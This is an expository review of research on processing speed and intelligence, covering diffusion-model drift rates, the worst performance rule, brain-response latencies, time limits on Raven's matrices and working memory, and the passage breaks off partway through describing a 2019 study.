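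The choice of tasks also matters. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested 255 students twice. A factor based on drift rates from five tasks correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.77 on the first occasion and 0.82 on the second, while a factor based on ordinary measures of processing speed correlated at only 0.50. Most of drift rate's advantage in this study probably comes from the use of more demanding tasks, not from the diffusion model used to estimate it. Three of the five tasks required people to ignore misleading information, such as arrows pointing the wrong way, and those three correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.75 even with ordinary scoring instead of the model.

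### The worst performance rule

People's slowest responses tend to predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. Larson and Alderton named this pattern the worst performance rule in 1990. To test it, researchers rank each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest, divide them into bands and correlate the average of each band with intelligence test scores. For example, *Validity of the Worst Performance Rule as a Function of Task Complexity* (Rammsayer and Troche, 2016) divided 30 responses from each of 245 adults into six bands of five.

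The diffusion model can explain this. A response is very fast when noise happens to push the evidence straight to a boundary, which can happen to anyone. It is slow when the evidence wanders between the boundaries, and a low drift rate prolongs the wandering. With Ann's drift rate of 0.2, the fastest tenth of decisions take less than 0.08 seconds and the slowest tenth take more than 0.49. With Ben's drift rate of 0.3, those times are 0.07 and 0.36. The higher drift rate shortens the fast decisions by only about 0.01 seconds but the slow ones by more than 0.13.

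The main rival explanation attributes slow responses to lapses of attention. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* proposes that people of lower ability have longer lapses, which produce very slow responses. When they are paying attention, they can be as quick as anyone else, so fast responses reveal little about ability. The two explanations partly overlap, because a person whose attention wanders would also gather evidence poorly. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* treats them as partly complementary.

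*A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 19 studies. The correlation between reaction time and intelligence was −0.18 for the fastest responses, −0.28 for the average and −0.33 for the slowest. Shared variance rose from about 3% to 8% and then to 11%, so most of the increase came between the fastest responses and the average. This does not fit well with the idea that lapses make the slowest responses especially revealing, since the correlation should then strengthen sharply at the slow end. The meta-analysis suggests "not-best performance rule" as a more accurate name, and Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020) used the term in the title of their paper, *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*

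The gentle rise is easier to reconcile with the diffusion model, but this is only weak evidence for the model, which is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Caution also affects the slow responses. Lowering the boundary separation from Ann's 0.12 to Cara's 0.08 reduces the time exceeded by the slowest tenth of decisions from 0.49 seconds to 0.27, a larger change than Ben's higher drift rate produces. If able people also tend to be careful, their caution could lengthen their slow responses enough to cancel out the advantage of a high drift rate.

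It is also unclear when the rule applies. In Rammsayer and Troche's study, it held for a measure of g based on 12 tests but not for the single test with the lowest loading on g. In the same study, slow responses correlated more strongly with g when people had to choose among lights than when only one light was possible. The meta-analysis, however, did not find that the rule was generally stronger in harder tasks.

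Dutilh and colleagues carried out the strictest test. They registered their analysis plan in advance and gave the analyst data with the working-memory scores shuffled, so that he could not adjust the model to get a preferred result. They did not find the worst performance rule. The data were 64 times as probable without the rule as with it for the easy grids, and 222 times as probable for the hard ones. These ratios fell to about 6 and 20 when the researchers dropped their assumption that slower people could not have better working memory. People with better working memory were more accurate but not faster, and slower people in general were also more accurate.

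Differences in caution could produce this pattern, because careful people take longer over the dots and may also do better on the memory tests. But the worst performance rule still did not consistently appear when the researchers compared people with similar levels of caution. This casts doubt on how general the rule is. It also shows that drift rate can correlate with mental ability in a group whose reaction times do not.

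### Timing the brain's response

Researchers can also use electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity during a decision. The response to a single stimulus is hard to pick out from the rest of that activity, so they average the recordings from many trials. The average has a series of peaks and troughs, which psychologists label P or N for positive or negative and number in order. The P1 and N1 come first and reflect sensory processing. Psychologists associate the P2, N2 and P3 with later steps, such as evaluating the stimulus, updating memory and choosing a response. A peak's latency is the time from the stimulus to the peak, typically about 300 milliseconds for the P3.

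Early findings about latency and intelligence were mixed. Schubert cites a 2005 review that counted ten studies in which more intelligent people had shorter latencies and twelve that found no significant relation. One reason may be that latencies from a single task are unreliable and reflect the task as much as the person.

Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) addressed this by combining three tasks and two laboratory sessions about eight months apart. They analysed data from 122 people of varied backgrounds, aged 18 to 60, who did the Hick task, a memory task and a letter-matching task while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Between sessions, they took a broad set of intelligence tests, from which the researchers estimated g.

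A latent variable based on the latencies of the later peaks (P2, N2 and P3) correlated with g at −0.89 and accounted for about 80% of the variance. Overall response speed in the same tasks correlated with g at only 0.43 and accounted for 18%. The latencies of the early peaks (P1 and N1) correlated with g at +0.33, so more intelligent people were slightly slower at the earliest stage. This is evidence against explanations that rest on a property of the whole brain, such as better insulation of its nerve fibres, because such a property should make all the peaks come earlier.

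A correlation of −0.89 is almost certainly too high. Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023), in *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, note that correlations this strong are extremely rare in research on individual differences. In a summary of 345 correlations from meta-analyses, all corrected for unreliability, only 12% reached 0.50. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 148 new people and analysed the recordings in 12 ways, varying how they filtered the signal, which electrodes they used as a reference and how they measured latency.

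The correlation between general latency and mental ability now ranged from −0.49 to −0.78, with an average of −0.59. The two therefore shared 24% to 61% of their variance, or about 35% at the average correlation. Adjusting for age made almost no difference. But these figures come from only eight of the 12 analyses. In the other four, which used the lightest filtering, the researchers could not find a general latency factor. The relation is robust when there is such a factor, but whether one appears depends partly on how researchers process the data.

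On average, the factor accounted for 11% of the variance in a single latency, and the average reliability of a latency was only 0.48. A correlation of −0.59 for the factor therefore implies a correlation of about −0.20 for one latency in one task (−0.59 × √0.11). The small studies usual in this field would often miss a correlation that weak, which helps to explain the earlier mixed results. *Exploring a Dynamic Template Matching Algorithm for the Automatic Extraction of P3* reports that picking out P3 peaks by hand still gives the most reliable and valid latencies, although this is slow and subjective.

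In 2018, Schubert, Nunez and colleagues modelled brain activity and decisions together to test whether faster brain processes lead to higher intelligence by increasing drift rate, the speed at which evidence builds up. Schubert and Frischkorn report that drift rate accounted for only a negligible part of the relation between brain timing and intelligence. An experiment with nicotine did not support a simple chain from speed to intelligence either. Schubert and Frischkorn suggest that the organisation of brain networks influences both brain timing and drift rate, and that both then contribute to intelligence.

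Reaction time and P3 latency may measure different things. *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* compared how each changed when 102 people remembered one, three or five digits. Reaction time rose steadily with the number of digits. P3 latency rose between one digit and three but did not keep rising in a straight line, so it apparently did not track the same search through memory.

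Brain latency is closer than drift rate to the ordinary meaning of speed, because its calculation does not include accuracy. But a shorter latency does not necessarily mean that each step runs faster. A P3 can come early because a person's neurons pass signals on quickly, or because the person spends less time on irrelevant information. Schubert favours the second kind of explanation, that short P3 latencies reflect more efficient suppression of irrelevant processing.

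### Is drift rate speed or the quality of evidence?

Drift rate is the rate at which evidence moves a person towards the correct answer, so it depends on how good the evidence is as well as how fast it arrives. Many psychologists call it "processing speed" or "speed of information uptake". If those names are accurate, the high correlations above are strong evidence that speed is closely related to intelligence, but the correlations could also reflect the quality of the evidence.

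One sign that drift rate isn't simply a measure of brain speed is that it rises when the stimulus is clearer. A person has a higher drift rate when judging a grid with 60% black dots than one with 55%, though their brain presumably hasn't sped up. Experimenters originally interpreted drift rate as the quality of the information in a stimulus.

The formula for v also combines speed and accuracy. If Ann kept her accuracy of 92% but halved her decision time, her estimated drift rate would rise by 41%, from 0.20 to 0.28. If she took the same time but raised her accuracy to 97%, it would rise by about 30%, to 0.26. A person can therefore have a high drift rate by being fast, accurate or both. In the Berlin and Basel study, people with better working memory had higher drift rates because they were more accurate, so it is strange that Dutilh and colleagues took the result as evidence of a shared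 processing speed.

The model also cannot always distinguish gathering evidence faster from gathering it with less noise, because multiplying v, a and s by the same number changes neither accuracy nor decision times. Researchers therefore have to fix one of the three, and *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* explains that they usually set s at 0.1 or 1 for everyone. Suppose that Dan gathers evidence at the same rate as Ann but with half the noise, and that he sets his boundaries half as far apart because he needs less protection from error. His results would look exactly like those of someone with Ann's noise and boundaries but twice her drift rate.

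Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, tried to separate speed from efficiency with a different model, the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the two totals race towards a threshold. The average of the rates at which they grow is the speed of accumulation. The difference between the rates is its efficiency, or how much better the person gathers evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one. With rates of 3 and 1, speed and efficiency are both 2. Raising the rates to 4 and 2 increases speed to 3 and leaves efficiency at 2, while changing them instead to 3.5 and 0.5 increases efficiency to 3 and leaves speed at 2.

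The researchers fitted both models to data from more than 1,000 adults aged 22 to 35, more than 9,000 American children aged 9 and 10, and 226 people who judged numbers of asterisks online. The first two groups had done two picture tasks. In the easier one, the 0-back, they decided whether each picture matched a target they had just seen. In the 2-back, they decided whether each picture matched the one shown two steps earlier, which required them to keep updating their memory.

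Across all the tasks, drift rate correlated with efficiency at 0.59 to 0.89 and with speed at only 0.14 to 0.35. Efficiency was also much more closely related to scores on a general battery of cognitive tests:

| Group and task | Variance in test scores explained by efficiency | Variance explained by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 0-back | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Adults, 2-back | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Children, 0-back | 14.8% | 0.3% |
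| Children, 2-back | 20.2% | 0.6% |

These results are strong evidence that drift rate mainly measures how well people separate relevant from irrelevant evidence. Weigard and colleagues suggest that this ability may depend on selective attention or cognitive control. Their evidence that speed is unimportant is weaker. For the adults' 2-back task, the 95% confidence interval for the variance explained by speed reached 5.3%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.23. Other researchers have interpreted this kind of speed as urgency or arousal, which may have little to do with how fast a person's brain can work.

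The race model has a scale problem like the diffusion model's. To fit it, Weigard and colleagues fixed how much the rate for the correct answer varies from trial to trial. If a person's rates and all the variation in them doubled, the fitted model would have the same rates as before and a threshold half as high, so a uniform increase in speed would look like a decrease in caution.

The diffusion model has a similar property, which gives another way to test whether intelligent people merely run the same process faster. If everything in Ann's decision process ran twice as fast, she would still be right 92% of the time but would decide in half the time. With the model's noise fixed at its usual value, her estimated drift rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.28 and her estimated boundary separation would fall from 0.12 to about 0.085. If intelligent people differed from others in this way, they should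 have higher drift rates and also lower boundary separations, which would make them appear less cautious. Studies have consistently found only the higher drift rates, so a general speeding-up is at best an incomplete explanation.

Speed could still help to produce better evidence. If Ann's process ran twice as fast, she could move her boundaries further apart and gather more evidence until her decisions again took 0.25 seconds. Her accuracy would rise from 92% to about 98%, and her extra speed would show up only as this gain in accuracy.

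## Timed and untimed intelligence tests

Most of the intelligence tests in studies of processing speed, including the AH4 in the Scottish studies, have a time limit, which favors people who work quickly. Part of the correlation between speed and intelligence could therefore come from the time limits.

### Speed tests and power tests

A speed test has easy items and too little time, while a power test has hard items and ample time. The American psychologist Harold Gulliksen described the pure cases in 1950. Scores on a pure speed test depend only on how many items people finish, because nobody makes mistakes. In a pure power test everybody tries every item, so scores differ only because some people make more mistakes. Reaction-time tasks are close to pure speed tests. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* (Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm, 2018) cites a classical definition of speed tasks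 as ones that anyone could solve given enough time.

Scores on most intelligence tests depend on both speed and accuracy. Suppose a test has ten equally difficult items and a limit of ten minutes. Eve spends 100 seconds on each item, so she reaches only six but gets them all right. Finn spends 60 seconds on each, reaches all ten and gets six right. Both score 6. Without the limit, Eve would score 10 and Finn would still score 6.

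A mixed test can build a correlation with speed into its scores. If everyone runs out of time, a person's expected score is

score = (T / t) × p

where T is the time limit, t is the time the person spends on each item and p is the proportion of those items that the person gets right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which pace and accuracy each contribute. If the two are unrelated and vary equally on the logarithmic scale, each accounts for half of the variance, and pace correlates with the score at √0.5, or about 0.71. A measure of reaction speed that correlated at 0.6 with pace, and not at all with accuracy, would then correlate at about 0.42 with the "intelligence" score. That is stronger than most of the correlations that researchers have found for reaction time, although speed in this example has nothing to do with whether a person can solve the problems.

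Psychologists set time limits mainly for convenience. The best-known test of fluid reasoning is Raven's matrices. Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the person picks the figure that completes the pattern. The test's designers meant people to take it without a time limit. They compared a timed version to a high-jump contest in which everyone must start at the lowest bar and time runs out before the best jumpers reach the highest bar they can clear. But Gonthier (2023) reports in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* that a few people in his laboratory spent more than an hour trying to solve every problem in the advanced version. Researchers now often allow 40 minutes for the advanced version's 36 problems, and some allow much less.

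Some psychologists would count the effect of speed as an advantage. If speed is a basic part of intelligence, as Jensen thought, a time limit makes a test more complete. Certain subtests of the widely used Wechsler scales already give bonus points for quick answers. Gonthier objects that pace also depends on motivation, personality and how careful a person chooses to be. There is also a problem of circularity. If a test rewards speed because its designers consider speed part of intelligence, its design partly produces the correlation between its scores and reaction time, so that correlation is poor evidence that speed produces the ability to reason.

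### What a time limit does to Raven's matrices

Scores on timed and untimed versions of Raven's matrices correlate very well, so a time limit mostly leaves people in the same order. The versions still may not be interchangeable, because they could differ in how strongly they correlate with processing speed. If two versions correlated at 0.9 and a measure of speed correlated at 0.3 with one of them, its correlation with the other could in principle be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69.

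In 2022, Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman published a meta-analysis of studies that used the matrices under different time limits. Gonthier cites meta-analytic evidence that a time limit substantially changes how scores on the matrices correlate with other measures, which suggests that people solve the problems differently when they have less time. Comparing studies cannot fully settle whether they do, because studies with short limits may also test different kinds of people. Randomly assigning people to time limits avoids this problem.

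Gonthier ran such an experiment with 295 students at the University of Rennes. Each did 18 problems from the advanced version with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Twenty minutes is the usual limit for that many problems, and almost everyone in the group without a limit finished within that time.

| Time limit | Average score out of 18 | Average time taken | Average confidence in answers | Correlation between time per problem and score |
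|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 11.9 minutes | 63% | 0.51 |
| 20 minutes | 9.2 | 10.1 minutes | 56% | 0.45 |
| 10 minutes | 8.5 | 8.0 minutes | 52% | 0.24 |

Scores fell even under the generous 20-minute limit, although hardly anyone ran out of time. The 99 people given 20 minutes failed to reach only four problems in total. Those given 10 minutes failed to reach 40, or about 0.4 each, yet their average score was two points lower than that of the group without a limit. The students with a limit hurried from the start, spending about 21 seconds on the first problem under either limit, compared with 30 seconds without one. Most had time to spare at the end.

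Hurrying also explained only part of the time limit's effect. Among students who spent equally long on a problem, those with a time limit were less likely to solve it. Students with the 10-minute limit also reported less often that they had worked out the missing figure before looking at the options. Gonthier thinks people under pressure probably checked their answers less, considered less of the information and perhaps guessed more. Anxiety may have contributed, but he did not measure it.

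The model of Eve and Finn is therefore too simple for this test. In the model, a time limit affects scores only by stopping people from reaching the later items, so an analyst could estimate its effect by counting unreached items. By that count, Gonthier's 20-minute test was almost a pure power test, yet the limit lowered the students' scores by more than a point on average.

### Time limits and working memory

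A time limit may also change which abilities a reasoning test depends on. *When are fluid intelligence and working memory isomorphic* (Chuderski, 2013) tested how closely working memory and fluid reasoning were related when people had half the recommended time for two reasoning tests and when they had almost no limit. According to Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, the study included 1,377 people aged 15 to 46, and the limits were 20 and 60 minutes. Under the short limit, the latent variables for working memory and reasoning were statistically indistinguishable. With ample time, working memory explained only 38% of the variance in reasoning (a correlation of 0.62).

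Chuderski's explanation is that people learn during the test. With enough time, they work out what kinds of pattern the problems use and can apply that knowledge to later ones, which partly makes up for poor working memory. A short time limit leaves little opportunity for this. In a second study, working memory again explained about a third of the variance in untimed reasoning, and a test of how well people learned new relations explained some of the rest. In 2015, Chuderski again reported that working memory and reasoning were nearly identical under severe time pressure. In his review of 26 earlier studies that used Raven's matrices, scores also correlated more strongly with working memory when the time limits were tighter.

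Chuderski's results suggest that hurried reasoning puts a heavier load on working memory. If a time limit only added processing speed to the score, we would expect working memory to explain less of the score, but it explained more. Whether working memory explains intelligence better than speed does is a separate question.

Gonthier's experiment gives only weak support to this account. The correlation between working memory and the matrices was 0.32 with no time limit, 0.34 with 20 minutes and 0.42 with 10. The differences are in the direction Chuderski would predict but are not statistically significant, and with fewer than 100 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The results are harder to reconcile with the claim that working memory and reasoning are nearly identical under time pressure. The 10-minute group had half the usual time, as Chuderski's hurried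 group did, and their scores had a reliability of 0.68. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 for the working-memory test, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about 0.57, well below 1. Gonthier's use of a single reasoning test and a sample of students may explain some of the gap.

### Models that separate speed from ability

Computers record how long a person spends on each item as well as whether the answer is right. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, describe several ways to use both kinds of data. The most popular is a model by the Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden, which gives each person an ability, θ, and a separate speed, τ. For each item,

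P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

log(response time) = β − τ + random variation

In the first equation, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it distinguishes people of different ability, and c is the chance of guessing the answer. In the second, β represents how long the item typically takes. For a matrix problem with eight options, c is 1/8. If a is 1 and b is 0, a person with an ability of 0 has a 56% chance of solving it, and a person with an ability of 1 has a 76% chance. If the problem typically takes 60 seconds, someone with a speed of 0.3 will typically take 44, and will also be about 26% quicker than average on every other item.

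Speed does not appear in the first equation, so working fast does not raise a person's estimated ability. If the analyst does not count Eve's four unreached items as mistakes, her estimated ability will be higher than Finn's and her estimated speed lower, although their scores are the same. The analyst can also estimate how strongly speed and ability correlate across people.

The model cannot predict how Finn would have scored if he had slowed down. Van der Linden notes that a person who paid more attention to accuracy would have a higher ability and a lower speed on the same test. Each estimate therefore applies only to the balance between speed and accuracy that the person chose.

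The model also assumes that, among people with the same ability and speed, those who take unusually long over an item are just as likely to get it right. *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* (Coomans, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) compared three types of model on pairs of problems from arithmetic, language learning, chess and other subjects. One type makes this assumption, another relaxes it, and the third is a "two-process" model, in which accuracy depends on whether the response was fast or slow.

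Partchev and De Boeck (2012) tested whether fast and slow correct answers draw on the same ability. An analyst can test this by labelling each response as fast or slow, then estimating one ability from a person's fast responses and another from the slow ones. If there is only one ability, the two estimates should agree apart from measurement error, and the items that are hard for people who answer quickly should also be hard for people who answer slowly. Scientific American mentions research suggesting that "fast intelligence" and "slow intelligence" are distinguishable.

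It is less clear what the two abilities would be. Gonthier notes that studies of this kind have not explained how the abilities differ. De Boeck and Jeon think the evidence suggests a contrast between automatic processes, such as recalling a fact, and controlled ones, such as reasoning in steps. They also say that other explanations fit the same results. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* examined verbal analogies, matrices and data from the ACT, an American college entrance test. In all three, some people did better or worse on particular items than their overall ability and the items' difficulty would predict. This pattern could come from two abilities or from differences in strategy.

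### Why harder items can reward slower work

In the studies that Gonthier reviews, slow responses tend to be less accurate on easy reasoning problems, but this relation weakens on harder ones and sometimes reverses. A slow response to an easy problem usually means that something has gone wrong. Hard problems may require several steps, so a quick response often means that the person has guessed or given up. Taking longer can therefore help on harder items, as Goldhammer and colleagues argued in 2014.

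More intelligent people tend to press the right button faster but take longer to finish a set of difficult puzzles when there is no time limit. Among the students without a time limit in Gonthier's experiment, time per problem correlated with total score at +0.51. Those two standard deviations above the average score spent about 26 seconds longer on each problem than those two standard deviations below it. In the Glasgow sample, by contrast, four-choice reaction time correlated with intelligence at −0.49.

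Other studies have similar findings. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* analysed 1,176 young adults and concluded that more intelligent people make complex decisions slowly. The main finding of *Faster ≠ Smarter* is that children of higher ability take longer to give incorrect answers, especially when the task suits their level. Presumably they keep trying for longer before settling on an answer. Danthiir, Wilhelm and Schacht (2005), in *Decision speed in intelligence tasks*, measured how quickly 186 people gave correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. Speeds on the two types of question formed distinct but related factors, and the relation between speed and ability depended on item difficulty.

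This does not show that the extra time makes able people more accurate. In Gonthier's experiment, the 10-minute limit cut the average time on the seventeenth problem from 73 seconds to 42, but on the second problem only from 19 to 16. If the hard problems required long thought, accuracy should have fallen most on those, but it fell by about the same amount throughout the test. Gonthier suggests that spending longer on a problem brings diminishing returns, so someone who has to stop early has often already found part of the solution. Able people may spend some of their time on hard problems more out of persistence than need.

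### A three-minute test

Short speeded tests are practical, especially in surveys with only a few minutes to measure ability. One of them, the mini-q, lasts three minutes and has 64 items. Each item shows a square, a triangle and a circle in a row, with two of the shapes close together and the third further away. The person decides whether a statement about the arrangement, such as "The triangle prefers the circle", is true. The items are easy, so the mini-q is close to a speed test, although each item requires a little reasoning.

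*Don't waste your time measuring intelligence* (Schubert, Löffler and colleagues, 2023) compared the mini-q, a three-minute test, with a 45-minute intelligence test in 140 adults aged 18 to 60. Participants got an average of 39 mini-q items right, or one every 4.6 seconds. The latent correlation between the mini-q and general ability was 0.57, or 0.50 after adjustment for age. A correlation of 0.57 is impressive for such a short test, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

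Schubert and colleagues then examined why scores on the two tests are related. Working memory accounted for 54% of the relation. Processing speed, which they measured as the drift rate in three reaction-time tasks, accounted for essentially none. On this evidence, the mini-q is useful because people must hold the statement in mind while they compare it with the shapes, not because it rewards quick perception.

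However, the result depends on the measure of speed. Weigard and colleagues found that drift rate tracks efficiency much more closely than speed, and its reliability in the three tasks was only 0.42 to 0.70. The intelligence test included a processing-speed scale, based on simple tasks that people had to do quickly and accurately. That scale predicted mini-q scores at least as well as the reasoning scale, with standardised weights of 0.34 for speed and 0.23 for reasoning. In an earlier study of 51 people, the mini-q correlated at 0.73 with clerical speed. The intelligence test counts this kind of speed towards general ability, so part of the correlation of 0.57 may arise because speed raises scores on both tests.

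The mini-q also did less well when Weise et al. (2024), in *Assessment of intelligence in three minutes*, gave it and a new parallel version to 163 student teachers. The original correlated with another intelligence test at only 0.25, and the parallel version at 0.47. Students vary less in ability than the general population, which would lower both correlations but would not explain why they differed so much.

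### Are clerical speed and reaction speed one ability?

The mini-q results raise the question of whether clerical speed and reaction speed are different abilities, as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model assumes. The two may form separate factors only because clerical tests are usually given on paper and reaction-time tasks on a computer.

Schmitz and Wilhelm (2019), in *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, describe studies that removed this difference in format. In one, people did typical reaction-time tasks on paper, and the resulting speed factor correlated perfectly with clerical speed. In another, people did typical clerical tasks on a computer, and the resulting factor was indistinguishable from reaction speed. Clerical speed and reaction speed therefore appear to be the same ability when both are tested in the same format.

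Schmitz and Wilhelm then gave people the same tasks on paper and on a computer. About 125 people, mostly students, searched for a target, compared sets of three characters and replaced characters according to a code. They did each task with numbers, letters and symbols. The general speed factors from the paper and computer tests correlated at only 0.64, so they shared 41% of their variance. Schmitz and Wilhelm conclude that the distinction between clerical and reaction speed is an artefact of test format.

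Speed on the computer tests correlated with working memory at 0.66, about as strongly as it did with speed on the same tasks on paper. This is a good reason to stop treating speed and working memory as separate abilities, but the computer and paper tests are not interchangeable, since speed on paper correlated with working memory at only 0.46. Writing and drawing take up much of the time in a paper test, and skill with a pencil probably has little to do with reasoning. The correlation may also be higher for the computer tests because people did the working-memory tasks on a computer too.

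### Whether speed predicts untimed scores

Removing the time limit from an intelligence test is the most direct way to find out how much the limit contributes to the correlation between speed and intelligence. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023) describes two older studies that did this and got different results. In 1986, Vernon and Kantor gave half of their participants timed intelligence tests and the other half untimed ones. Reaction speed correlated slightly more strongly with the untimed scores, though the difference was not significant. In 2002, Wilhelm and Schulze gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests. Speed was related to both, but more strongly to the timed scores. They concluded that timed scores combine reasoning with speed and so exaggerate the relation between the two.

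Differences in how the researchers measured speed may explain the disagreement. Vernon and Kantor used reaction-time tasks on a computer. Wilhelm and Schulze used clerical tests on paper, which reward many of the same things as a timed reasoning test, such as working steadily through a page before time runs out.

The 2023 University of Bern study tried to separate the effect of the time limit statistically. Its 200 participants took a four-part reasoning test, with a limit of three or four minutes for each part, and a version of the Hick task with one, two or four possible signals. The researchers reasoned that running out of time affects the last items in each part more than the earlier ones. They therefore fitted one factor that influenced all the items equally, to represent reasoning, and another whose influence grew towards the end, to represent the time limit.

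Reasoning correlated with reaction time at −0.42 before this separation and −0.32 after it, so the shared variance fell from about 18% to 10%. The factor for the time limit correlated with reaction time at −0.25. Speed therefore still predicted reasoning with the effect of the time limit removed, but ignoring the limit would have overstated the relation.

The separation may not have been complete. Gonthier found that a time limit lowers accuracy from the first item, and he advises against estimating its effect from the later items alone. Any early effect would remain in the reasoning factor, so the correlation of −0.32 could still be too strong. The Bern researchers acknowledge that the factor for the time limit may also include fatigue and differences in how fast people learn the rules.

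They next divided reaction time into a basic part, which was the same in all three conditions, and a part that grew with the number of signals. The reasoning factor correlated at −0.48 with the part that grew and −0.07 with the basic part. The factor for the time limit correlated at −0.02 with the part that grew and −0.29 with the basic part. The speed needed to see a signal and press a button therefore seems to help people finish a timed test but seems unrelated to how well they reason.

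The part that grew resembles the slope of the Hick task, which has usually been a poor predictor of intelligence. But the researchers estimated it as a latent variable, which should reduce the measurement error that makes an ordinary slope unreliable. They also fixed its correlation with the basic part at zero, and a different assumption could have divided the variance differently. Their estimates imply that, if reaction times were measured without error, reasoning would correlate at about −0.22 with reaction times to one signal and −0.43 with reaction times to four. Similarly, Vernon and Kantor's untimed scores correlated most strongly with the reaction-time tasks that took people longest.

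## Speed compared with working memory and attention

People who are quick at simple tasks tend to reason better even when they have ample time, so time limits cannot fully explain the link between speed and reasoning. Speed might make people better at reasoning, or people who control their attention well or can hold more in working memory might do better at both. Psychologists have mostly tried to decide between these explanations by measuring all of these abilities in the same people and comparing how well each one predicts reasoning.

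### The rival explanations

Arthur Jensen and Timothy Salthouse, an American psychologist who studies ageing, argued that faster processing makes people more able. In 1996, Salthouse proposed two mechanisms. In the first, limited time, a slow person doesn't finish before a deadline. In the second, simultaneity, a slow person loses the result of an early step before they can use it in a later one, which could affect reasoning even on an untimed test.

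Suppose an item in memory fades after 2 seconds. Gina takes 0.4 seconds over each mental operation and Hugo takes 0.5, so Gina can do five operations before the item fades and Hugo only four. Hugo cannot solve a problem that needs five operations on that item, even with unlimited time, unless he refreshes the item or writes it down. If his memories lasted 2.5 seconds, he could also do five. The number of operations is the fading time divided by the time per operation, so a test that counts how much people can keep track of cannot distinguish quick processing from durable memory.

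Attention could also influence speed, since people who keep their minds on a task should respond quickly even when the task is easy. Mashburn and colleagues defend a version of this view. Salthouse, Pink and Tucker-Drob (2007) instead interpreted fluid reasoning as a broad ability that contributes to many kinds of effortful processing, including working memory, although Salthouse had been a leading advocate of the speed theory.

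Another possibility is that some property of the brain produces both speed and ability. Mashburn and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human neurons by Goriounova and colleagues, in which people with higher IQs had cells that fired at a higher rate. These cells also had longer and more complex branches, which suggests they had more connections with other cells. Mashburn and colleagues think the connections matter more than the firing rate.

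Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory and Han van der Maas's mutualism theory both explain general intelligence without a single cause. Kovacs and Conway think the overlapping processes are mainly ones that control attention, so a weakness in them lowers scores on many tests at once. If mutualism is right, speed and reasoning could each improve the other.

These explanations differ in what should happen if someone could change one ability directly:

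| Explanation | Effect of making simple operations faster | Effect of improving attention |
|---|---|---|
| Speed causes ability | Reasoning improves | Reasoning improves only if speed does |
| Attention causes both | Reasoning stays the same | Speed and reasoning both improve |
| A property of the brain causes both | Reasoning stays the same | Speed and reasoning stay the same |
| Tests use overlapping processes | Only tests that use the faster processes improve | Most tests improve |
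| Abilities support one another | Reasoning improves gradually | Speed and reasoning improve gradually |

Such changes are hard to make, so most of the evidence consists of correlations.

### How structural models compare predictors

Researchers usually analyse these correlations with a structural equation model:

1. They give each person several tests of speed, working memory and reasoning.
2. They estimate a latent variable for each ability, which removes much of the measurement error.
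3. They draw arrows from the supposed causes to reasoning.
4. Software finds the weights for the arrows that best reproduce the observed correlations.

With speed (S) and working memory (W) as predictors of reasoning (R), the weight for speed is

(r<sub>SR</sub> − r<sub>WR</sub> × r<sub>SW</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>SW</sub>²)

where each r is the correlation between two of the abilities. The weight is the predicted difference in reasoning between two people who have equal working memory but differ in speed by one standard deviation.

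Suppose that reasoning correlates at 0.8 with working memory and 0.4 with speed, and that speed and working memory correlate at 0.5. In a regression that predicts reasoning from both, the standardized weight for speed is (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.75, which is zero, and the weight for working memory is 0.8. Faster people tend to reason better in this example, but knowing their speed adds nothing to a prediction that already uses working memory. These figures are realistic. Kyllonen and Christal's 1990 study of Air Force recruits, as described by Mashburn and colleagues, found that reasoning correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 with working memory and only 0.25 to 0.42 with speed.

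### Two studies with opposite conclusions

The American psychologist Randall Engle and his colleagues think working memory predicts reasoning because it depends on executive attention, the ability to stay focused on a goal and resist distraction. To isolate this ability, they compare two kinds of memory test. In a simple span task, people repeat back a list of words. In a complex span task, they also do something else between the words, such as checking sums.

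In *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence*, Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999) gave 133 people 11 simple-span and complex-span memory tasks. The latent variables for simple and complex span correlated at 0.68. When both were in the model, complex span predicted fluid reasoning with a weight of 0.59, while the weight for simple span was −0.13.

Conway, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *A latent variable analysis of working memory capacity, short-term memory capacity*, added speed to the comparison. They measured it with two item-comparison tests and one symbol-copying test. They then removed what complex span shared with simple span and treated the remainder of complex span as executive attention. This remainder predicted fluid reasoning with a weight of 0.60, and neither speed nor simple span was a significant predictor. Speed was almost unrelated to the remainder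 (−0.06), so any overlap between speed and working memory apparently came from simple storage.

Frischkorn, Schubert and Hagemann (2019), in *Processing speed, working memory, and executive functions*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about attention. They tested 101 people aged 18 to 61 on three tasks that are supposed to require executive functions, the separate skills that make up the control of attention:

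- Switching: people judged digits by one of two rules, depending on the digit's colour.
- Updating: they decided whether each letter matched the one shown two steps earlier.
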